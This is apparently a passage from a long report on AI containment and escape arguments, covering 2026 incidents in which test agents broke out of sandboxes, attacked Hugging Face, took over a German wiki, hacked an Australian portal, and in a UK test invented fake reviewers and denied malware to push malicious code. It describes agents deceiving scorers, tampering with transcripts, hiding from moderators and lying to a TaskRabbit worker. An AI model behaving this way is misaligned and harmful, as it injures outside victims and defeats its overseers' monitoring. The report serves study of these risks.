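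The agents' success weakens the objection in one setting, where a company runs many copies of a model on shared machines and may have unintentionally supplied both the sender and the receiver. If one copy is isolated and another has internet access, a slow link between them could matter a great deal, because the isolated copy could pass on a secret and the connected one could act on it. But the connected copy can already reach the outside world, so the operator's larger problem is what that copy may do with its own access.

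Bostrom also argued that a prepared receiver may be unnecessary, because the people who study an isolated system are receivers themselves. They can learn something from its power consumption, its memory use or the traces it leaves after they shut it down. An AI that expected this could choose its behaviour to influence them, for example by "malfunctioning" in whatever way made them most likely to switch it on again. This requires no radio or knowing accomplice, but the observers must react as the AI predicts. A memory chart gives the AI far fewer ways to influence them than a conversation would.

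Defenders of the radio example use it to represent all the escape routes that nobody has foreseen, so they don't have to claim that radio is a likely one. Danaher, in his summary for the IEET, asks how many readers had thought of the radio problem before someone pointed it out. A metal enclosure deals with the problem once it is known, but Bostrom was worried about the next weakness of this kind, so he recommended physical confinement only as "icing on the cake".

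He also proposed, in an endnote, a rule for how much confidence people should lose after such surprises. Someone who has been certain *N* times that a system was now safe, and wrong every time, should next time assign a probability of at most 1/(*N* + 1) that it is safe. The limit is 50% after one mistake and 20% after four.

Its weakness is that it counts every mistake equally. A leak of eight bits an hour to the next desk and a forgotten internet connection would each add one to *N*, though only the internet connection could let the weights out. Operators can also guard against some channels without foreseeing them. Nearly all known channels need a receiver within tens of metres, so keeping phones and other computers well away from the isolated machine should also stop many undiscovered ones.

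## How AI agents got out of test environments in 2026

In the cases known from 2026, AI agents got out of their test environments through flaws in the software around them or connections that people had left open by mistake. They were usually trying to do better on a test. They did not persuade a guard or signal through hardware.

### From a missing file to a message board

The best-documented case began on 8 May, during a training run, when OpenAI asked an agent to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, although the agent had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task, according to its technical report on the events that followed. The agent kept trying, and eventually attacked one of the few services it could reach, an internal store from which agents fetched software packages. The attack failed, but it left a file in the store.

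Four days later, another agent needed a file it couldn't get and reasoned that agents elsewhere might have it, so it left a note in the package store asking for a copy. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for fetching packages, so they could post without breaking into anything. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly by using what they had read on the board. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access.

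In late June, agents took administrator control of the store while working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test, but those on call decided they didn't need to stop it. On 4 July the store failed under the volume of the agents' activity. OpenAI took it offline, set up a fresh copy and blocked the flaw. When it resumed its tests on 7 July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not yet understood why the message board mattered.

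### The break-in at Hugging Face

The new tests involved tens of thousands of agents. Many ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. Others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards turned off so that OpenAI could measure its full ability.

Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. Many targets could not be broken into that way. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

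The agents had a new board running by the evening of 8 July. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents used it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

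Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have received a perfect score by handing in their flags. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help the others.

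This search led them to Hugging Face, where they looked for clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. The next day agents found flaws in the company's own systems, and by early on 12 July they had administrator-level access to parts of them. According to OpenAI's report, agents ran their own commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They learned little about the scorer. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

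OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected its data. On 19 July, agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems set off an alarm, and while investigating, the company realised that the two incidents were connected. It began shutting down the tests on 20 July and stopped running the research model altogether on 25 July.

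These agents left the sandbox and acted against a company that had no part in the test. The models were still running on OpenAI's computers, so the agents were not operating independently.

The break-in at OpenAI matters more for independent operation than the one at Hugging Face, because developers keep the weights of unreleased models on their own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. So even a company that can stop an agent at any moment may have to find and undo what it has left for other agents to use.

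### What the investigators could see

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned on two, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. The company chose the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message board in May and the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July. Both sides agreed that the investigators would not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the report marks. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

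The investigators needed AI models to help read the transcripts because there were about 1,300 of them, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

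The agents had also tampered with some of the records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the examples METR found were small trials in which the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to find.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes from a copy of the board. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. The agents' motives are less certain, because an AI classified them and nobody had time to check its work carefully. METR reports that 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time wanted information about the scorer or access to it.

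Some critics objected to the arrangement. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who argued that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access and wants to keep that access. Peter Wildeford, who studies AI policy, compared the review to a plane crash investigation in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of logs. METR acknowledges that its investigators worried their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. The report is still much better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, particularly on what the agents did, but it did not cover how common such behaviour is.

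### The German wiki

While some agents were leaving notes inside OpenAI, others were leaving them on a public website. Seetharaman and Satter revealed this on 4 September in the Reuters article *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone could edit. The agents shared test answers, ways around OpenAI's restrictions and advice on hiding what they were doing. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts the total at 18,000 messages under 3,700 names.

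According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents began posting on 24 May, and a human moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. Nolan reports that it stopped after visits from people or systems linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that the company had shut the agents down.

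This was outside action, since the agents took over somebody else's website for a purpose its owner had not agreed to. They also seem to have tried to tamper with the site. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, called this attempted hacking, but OpenAI disagreed. The agents tried to keep their messages available after individual agents had shut down. Only the messages would have survived, so this does not seem to have been an attempt at independent operation. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it.

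### An Australian government portal

On 23 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. His account and OpenAI's, both reported in ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026), agree on the main facts. The agent was looking up answers to questions about Australia during an internal test. When the site blocked its requests, it got around the blocks and reached non-public files. Albanese also said that the agent wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and said it had seen overall health statistics and the names of internal files.

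TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 June. Nobody appears to have noticed in time to stop it. OpenAI discovered it in August, while reviewing past activity by its models, and told Australian officials on 10 September. The agent already had internet access for its research, so it did not need to leave a sandbox.

### A wrong connection and a slow shutdown

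Irregular, a company that tests AI models for OpenAI and others, told the models that they had no internet access, but it had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake. In one exercise, the target's made-up name matched a real web address. A model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the simulation, and then found and used login details for it. OpenAI (2026) stressed in August that the model had not performed a sophisticated escape or used a previously unknown flaw. Irregular stopped the tests and notified those affected.

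This model left the sandbox and acted outside it, but showed no sign of knowing it had left. A break-in does the same harm to a website's owner whether or not the model knows it has left, but the case is no evidence of whether a model would try to get out.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests that unintentionally gave them internet access, according to Sibenco, a secondary source. That month, the UK AI Security Institute halted some of its tests after agents from two companies acted outside the permitted area.

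The agent of 20 September did leave a sandbox through a flaw, and this time OpenAI's monitoring detected it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes how an agent in training used a gap in the network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot, presumably for help with its task. An alarm went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alarm. OpenAI paused all training and testing of its most capable models and said it would not resume training this one.

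The agent did little harm, but the delay of two and a half hours matters for the later steps of the escape argument, because in July the agents went from running commands on a single Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

These are only the cases that somebody has found or disclosed. Fortune (2026) reported in September that independent researchers had found more websites where agents, apparently from OpenAI, had posted messages or shared data. Later that month, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary system for disclosing such behaviour and added six reports from the previous six months. Nolan found no American law that required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. OpenAI's large share of the known cases may therefore be partly due to how closely people have examined its agents.

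### Means to a better score

The agents at OpenAI behaved much like the Super Mario player that Babcock and colleagues imagined, which broke out of its game solely to raise its score. The internet was useful to them because it might hold answers or reveal how to fool the scorer, and they showed no sign of wanting freedom. A possible exception is ROME, an agent that mined cryptocurrency during training.

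The Hugging Face incident also offers some evidence on instrumental convergence. METR had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents, and it found that 66 showed an interest in obtaining login details or shared computing infrastructure that went beyond any particular use for them. As instrumental convergence predicts, a narrow goal led them to collect things useful for many goals.

The agents were much less concerned with survival. Some volunteered for experiments that they expected to end their runs. One reasoned that sacrificing itself was rational because its prospects were already close to worthless. It believed that the scorer would fail it anyway for seeing its flag too early. This behavior can still fit the theory, because continued existence is useful to an agent only while it can advance the agent's goal. But it shows that an agent may seek resources without trying to stay switched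 on, and only a tendency to stay switched on would give it a direct reason to pursue independent operation.

### Bad tests or bad behaviour

People disagree about how much the tests are to blame. Seetharaman and Satter note that many have played down such incidents as a natural result of cybersecurity testing, in which companies ask models to attack things. OpenAI's own report has plenty of evidence for this view. The company set impossible tasks, turned off safeguards and gave a huge number of agents access to one shared service. It restarted the tests two days after learning that agents had taken control of that service. OpenAI calls the result an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI tested them with the instructions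 and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT.

That is a large improvement, but it may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers in July, about seven would have remained. A single agent found both the Hugging Face login details and the first way to extract files from the company's servers, and hundreds of others then joined in. With fewer agents willing to attack, such a discovery would be less likely but still possible.

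The investigation by Cotra, Wijk and Greenblatt gives the best reason to treat the incident as a serious warning. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. In the transcripts the investigators examined on this point, agents often acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside their task, and sometimes asked whether attacking it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. A badly designed test can explain why the agents wanted a way around the task and how they reached the internet, but not why they carried on after recognising that they had no permission. In its report, OpenAI attributes this partly to training, during which agents sometimes earned rewards by exploiting the systems around them, and did so more often as training went on.

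The other incidents also suggest that hacking tests don't explain every case. The Australian agent was looking up statistics. Ars Technica thought the wiki agents were probably in a test of hacking ability, but the name of one of their backup pages referred to construction wages, which suggests ordinary research. Olejnik concluded that such behaviour may not be confined to cybersecurity tests. Clark (2026) suggested in *Import AI 472* that agent escapes may be "the new normal" as models become more capable.

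The agents were only pursuing the score OpenAI had asked them to pursue. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander argues that this isn't reassuring, using an old thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips. The comparison is a good reply to people who think an AI needs hostile aims to be dangerous, but it doesn't show that the agents of 2026 had anything like the paperclip maker's abilities.

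The tests and the agents can both be at fault, and containment has to account for both. A sandbox has to hold even when its designers make ordinary mistakes, and the sandboxes at OpenAI and Irregular didn't. Better tests would remove some of the reasons and opportunities to get out, but the people who design them will make mistakes too, and the agents looking for those mistakes will probably be more capable.

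The agents sometimes held back. One recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and refused to take part. Another found that it could send email from a system the agents had broken into, and considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It asked the other agents to approve or veto the plan because it might count as social engineering. METR reports that ethical objections stopped the plan, even though hundreds of the same agents were willing to break into a company's servers.

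## Deceiving and recruiting people online

The agents that broke into Hugging Face dropped a plan to email a researcher because it might count as social engineering. About two weeks later, in tests at the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 spent more than a day trying to deceive people who were connected to a public software project and had no part in the testing.

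An isolated AI has to persuade one person, whom its operators have chosen, warned and told to refuse. An AI with network access can approach many people and drop the suspicious ones. It can look people up beforehand and pick those with useful access. It can also pose as a person, whereas the gatekeeper in the AI-box experiment always knew who was asking to be let out. Most strangers don't know that they are guarding anything, so they have no rule about what to refuse.

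Repeated attempts improve the AI's chances, as they would with a human gatekeeper, and online it can approach many people at once. But strangers can warn each other, and websites can close the AI's accounts after complaints. A gatekeeper can also release the AI, while most strangers could do it only a small favour, and those with access to something valuable are often more careful.

### The TaskRabbit worker

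The best-known case of an AI lying to a stranger became public in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became METR, had tested an early version. An agent running on the model needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs, so it hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a site where people do odd jobs for pay. The worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether it was a robot. The agent said no and claimed that a vision impairment made the images hard to see.

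People who retell the story often leave out how much the researchers contributed. The transcript in Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* shows that the plan was theirs. They told the agent that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to get past one. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The agent had no working browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it, and was "fairly forgiving" when its commands were unclear. When another CAPTCHA stopped the agent, it planned to give the puzzle to a copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. A researcher deleted that idea and added a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

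The model came up with the lie itself. Just before replying, it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The lie gained it almost nothing, because the worker had already finished the original job and solved one CAPTCHA before asking the question. The worker provided only one more answer after the lie, and that puzzle had expired by the time the agent had left a five-star review, added a 10% tip and gone back to use the answer. The researcher ended the test at that point.

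Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected in 2023 to accounts that made GPT-4 look more independent than it was. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems misled people, cites Mitchell's point that a human evaluator gave the model hints several times when it got stuck. The transcript marks only one hint, though the researcher at the browser was helping throughout. The survey still counts the case as deception because nobody had suggested that the model lie.

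Both points are right, and they concern different abilities. One example is enough to show that a model could lie to a stranger when the truth seemed inconvenient, but the test doesn't show that the model could have thought of hiring someone, found the money and managed the job alone. The researchers even helped with the lie, because they had already given the agent a human name to use. It's also unclear whether the lie was necessary. The worker had been paid and asked the question with a laugh, so they might have solved the second puzzle even if they had been told the client was a robot.

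The Alignment Research Center allowed this help on purpose, to get an idea of what slightly better models might do, but stopped giving it in the next study.

### From a wrong name to a working email

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, tested four agents on 12 tasks. One task was phishing, which means sending a message that tricks someone into giving up login details or opening something harmful. The target was a real student who had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted every email. Over more than a hundred actions, an agent drafted a plausible invitation, but it had researched a different person with the same name. It also refused to continue ten times, in about 6% of its actions, and the researchers overrode each refusal.

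Agents of that generation often could not open an email account. Kinniment and colleagues judged them far from able to sustain themselves in the outside world, but warned that an AI running as thousands or millions of copies could do serious harm with simple methods such as blackmail and manipulation.

A year later, AI-written phishing emails worked about as well as those written by human experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues compared four kinds of email on 101 participants. Among participants sent emails that an AI produced without human help, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts. The rate was 56% when a person had checked the AI's work, and 12% for ordinary, untargeted phishing emails.

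With an average of about 25 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether the AI was somewhat better or worse than the experts, but the gap between 54% and 12% is too large to be due to chance. Clicking a link is a small concession. Someone who clicks may still notice a false login page, and may not be willing to do an unexplained favour for a stranger, let alone keep doing favours for weeks. So these rates are better evidence of how an AI might steal access than of how it might recruit people.

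### The UK tests of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had agents working on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The agents had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a flag. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions that were against real people or organisations or used outside services.

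According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The five remaining models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind, so nine in 43 is not a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's usual rate.

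In the worst case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target uses. The agent searched the internet for terms related to the test and found a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It appears to have connected the project with its task by mistake, according to UK AISI's technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). It then proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code.

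The project's human maintainers had to approve the change before it could take effect. The agent researched them and invented several people. One posed as an independent reviewer and endorsed the code, and others wrote to the maintainers directly. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It then posted support for the denial as the invented reviewer, timed to look like "independent feedback", and publicly thanked the reviewer for the verification. It also considered coming back under a new name.

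A maintainer refused the code. Someone else suspected it was malicious and ran it in a closed environment built for running such code, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. UK AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

The agent also targeted the AI coding assistants that many programmers use, leaving hidden instructions in the hope that one of them would carry them out. Separately, an agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left for them. No agent is reported to have gained any other helpers.

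GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were milder. OpenAI says the model reused a login credential that another company's agent had left in public, and made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. The code was meant for the simulated network, and the arrangement didn't work. OpenAI doesn't mention any attempt to deceive a person.

On the morning of 28 July, monitoring by UK AISI's security team picked up unusual data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The team detected the agent through this traffic rather than through its false identities. Nobody had set up monitoring to follow the tests as they ran, so an agent that deceived people over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

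### An open door and some faulty instructions

The agents acted on the outside world, but none left its sandbox. UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it found no sign that they had tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems. It had also turned off the developers' "cyber classifiers", filters that block dangerous requests and behaviour. The public can't use the models without these filters.

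Some of the instructions also contained mistakes, which in a number of runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope. OpenAI's impossible tasks had a similar effect the same month. But UK AISI doesn't think these mistakes fully explain the behavior, because in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

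The agents had been told which simulated networks they could attack, and their instructions named several systems that were off limits. Nobody had told them what they could do on the open internet, or that they must not deceive people. UK AISI had not thought that models trained to behave well would need such a warning. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" in these conditions, and was more surprised that the agents had no network restrictions.

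Experts disagreed about how far the testers were at fault. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the summer's incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and UK AISI had done so on purpose. In all of them, he thought, nobody was monitoring the agents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, agreed that monitoring should have been in place but called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice".

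### Did the agent think the maintainer was real?

In August, UK AISI could not tell whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed that the people it was targeting were part of an exercise or knew it was deceiving real people. The model had referred to them as "personas" and had stated that they were simulated. Knowingly deceiving a real person is a worse fault than mistaking them for part of an exercise, because better information would not correct it.

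The institute then ran experiments to find out. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, started from the summary of earlier work that the model had to rely on just before it submitted the malicious code. They added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 steps, with a second program simulating the responses so that nothing reached the outside world, or stopped and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

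After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task, the additions made no difference, and it continued the attack in every sample even with all 16 in place. When the researchers then added a section stating outright that it should not attack, attacks fell to three of 25 samples.

So a factual mistake can't fully explain the model's behaviour. When asked for a judgement, the model gave a correct one based on the same information that had no visible effect on its behaviour during the challenge. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make the model behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without details of how Anthropic had trained it.

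Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they would say, if asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends partly on which question the models are asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, didn't attack at all. That may be good news, but the researchers think that this may partly be because the model suspected it was being tested.

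The models also reasoned badly about who they were dealing with. In one example, Mythos 5 saw that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, although a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated, and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. They saw no equally bad arguments that the maintainer was real.

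They take this as support for "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on. Another possible explanation is that developers train and test these models in so many simulations that a model might assume any new situation is also a simulation. It would then consistently err in the same direction without any motive. But this doesn't explain the attacks that continued when the model could give the right answer. Many attacking runs also contained no explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% did.

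The follow-up experiments were simulations, so a model that suspected this was correct. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. They still advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model says that nothing is real, as Mythos 5 wrongly did in July.

This kind of bad reasoning also makes a model harder to supervise. A monitor that checks an agent's reasoning for ill intent may find only a confident statement that everyone involved is fictional. Anthropic analysed the earlier incident in its own tests and concluded that its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour for this reason.

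Not all newer models have improved in the way Opus 5.5 may have. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested it in simulated challenges with its filters off. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model took unapproved attack actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from organisations with a stake in the findings. UK AISI was investigating its own test, and Anthropic was investigating its own model. In August UK AISI planned an independent review by METR, and by the autumn it was sharing the transcripts, but METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December. METR's separate agreement with Anthropic covers the company's accidentally connected tests, not this incident.

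### New behaviour, familiar defences

Mitchell thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind these incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. She sees the behaviour as the latest form of an old problem, in which systems find a shortcut that meets their given goal but violates their designers' intent. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls a similar idea "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Mitchell worries more about people who deliberately equip capable agents to do harm.

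Hobbhahn is more alarmed. He points out that models from several developers behave this way even though the developers have billions of dollars in financial incentives to prevent it, which suggests that the problem is hard to fix.

Mitchell's description fits the break-ins of that summer better than it fits this case. UK AISI asked its agents to attack a simulated network, not to deceive a programmer. But it also told them to act as cybersecurity experts, and human attackers routinely use deception, so deceiving someone was a small step from their instructions. The two views are compatible, because the testers made the behaviour possible and the model turned to deceiving strangers without anyone suggesting it.

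In 2023, GPT-4 told one lie when a worker happened to ask it a question, using a name the researchers had invented and with a person operating its browser. Mythos 5, by contrast, made up several people itself, kept their stories consistent with each other, and changed its approach when someone challenged it. UK AISI had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

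Agents' judgement in choosing targets has changed less. GPT-4 tried to phish the wrong person, and Mythos 5 targeted the wrong project, so it would have been no closer to its flag even if the maintainer had approved its code. The mistake is reassuring because it shows a limit to the agent's competence, but the maintainer would have been no less a victim of the attack.

The attack also failed completely, without any special defence. A maintainer read the code and rejected it, and a bystander recognised malware and handled it safely. People who maintain public software expect some strangers to send them harmful code, so they are harder to fool than most people. The phishing experiment suggests that some other targets would have been less careful.

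UK AISI judged that "in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow", because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The clearest example is the person who ran the malicious code in a closed environment because they were already suspicious. If they had run it on their everyday computer, the agent would have had access to that computer instead.

The outcome of many attempts is harder to predict. An agent that approached a hundred projects would need only one inattentive maintainer, but it would also leave evidence at every project. This agent's single attempt drew a public warning and set off an alarm within days. A campaign among strangers gets more conspicuous as it grows, whereas deceiving one guard in private can stay secret. Whether an AI would find a careless maintainer before somebody shut it down depends on how quickly people report such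 attempts and act on the reports. In July, someone who had looked at the code gave the public warning, and the agent still argued back.

Even a successful deception would have supported only part of the escape argument. A maintainer who approved the code would have unknowingly given the agent a way into other people's computers, but would not have agreed to anything further. An AI trying to operate independently would need people to keep helping it, and a trick that works once is a poor basis for that. The TaskRabbit worker did come back to help several times, but was paid with the researchers' money.

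## Earning money online and paying people

An AI acting on its own would have to earn money to pay its helpers. If it could pay them, it might keep them working for months, and in the escape argument it would later use the same income to pay for computers.

### Why a body may not matter

Many people already do all their work through a screen, which is the usual reply to the common doubt that a program could do much harm without hands. Holden Karnofsky makes a version of this argument in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*. He imagines a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He argues that we should worry about a large population of AIs without bodies for the same reason we should worry about these humans. The AIs in his argument don't need to be smarter than people, because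 their numbers and resources could come to rival ours.

An AI could also get people to do its physical work. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of human assistants and no robots. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* similarly argues that a lone superintelligence could make use of human civilisation, whereas a lone human among lions would soon die because they would have nothing to build from.

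The comparison with remote workers is good evidence that a lot of paid work can be done without a body, but weaker evidence that an AI could get hired and paid. A programmer who has never met her employer still has a legal name, a bank account and former clients who will vouch for her, and she can go to court if somebody doesn't pay. Karnofsky's distant humans would have none of this, and the analogy leaves out how they would get paid.

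To live off its earnings, an AI would have to produce work that people will buy, find and keep clients, and receive and hold on to the money. It could be excellent at the work and still fail at the rest, as many human freelancers do.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests the quality of the work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, released it in October 2025. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) bought samples of finished work, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace, and kept 240 projects. Professionals had spent more than 6,000 hours on these projects, which were worth $143,991 in total. The median price was $200, but the most expensive project cost over $10,000. The work includes product designs, architectural plans, animated advertisements, sound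 effects and data analysis.

An agent gets the brief and the files needed for the job. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether it is at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

At first, the best agent, Manus, produced passing work on only six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Many failures were elementary. Agents handed in corrupt files, drawings that looked like a child's, and in one case an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes.

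Import AI (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1% on the index. That figure was provisional. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had results for only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before they finished testing. If Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, or about 38 projects. Another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, scored 8.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

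Better models don't account for all of the sixfold rise over about nine months. The first agents could spend at most $30 on each project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The testers had also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work and sent it back for revision. These changes are reasonable for testing what a model can do, but a model that had to fund itself would have to pay for them out of its earnings.

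The 15.8% figure may be too low for the end of 2026. Anthropic has released newer models since, and AI has also improved on similar work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Both models scored 65% on average, whereas in an earlier trial at Epoch, AI had failed every task that one of its researchers set. But the 65% measures how well the work met a list of requirements, while the Remote Labor Index counts a project only if a client would accept the whole thing. A client may pay nothing for a floor plan that meets two thirds of the requirements.

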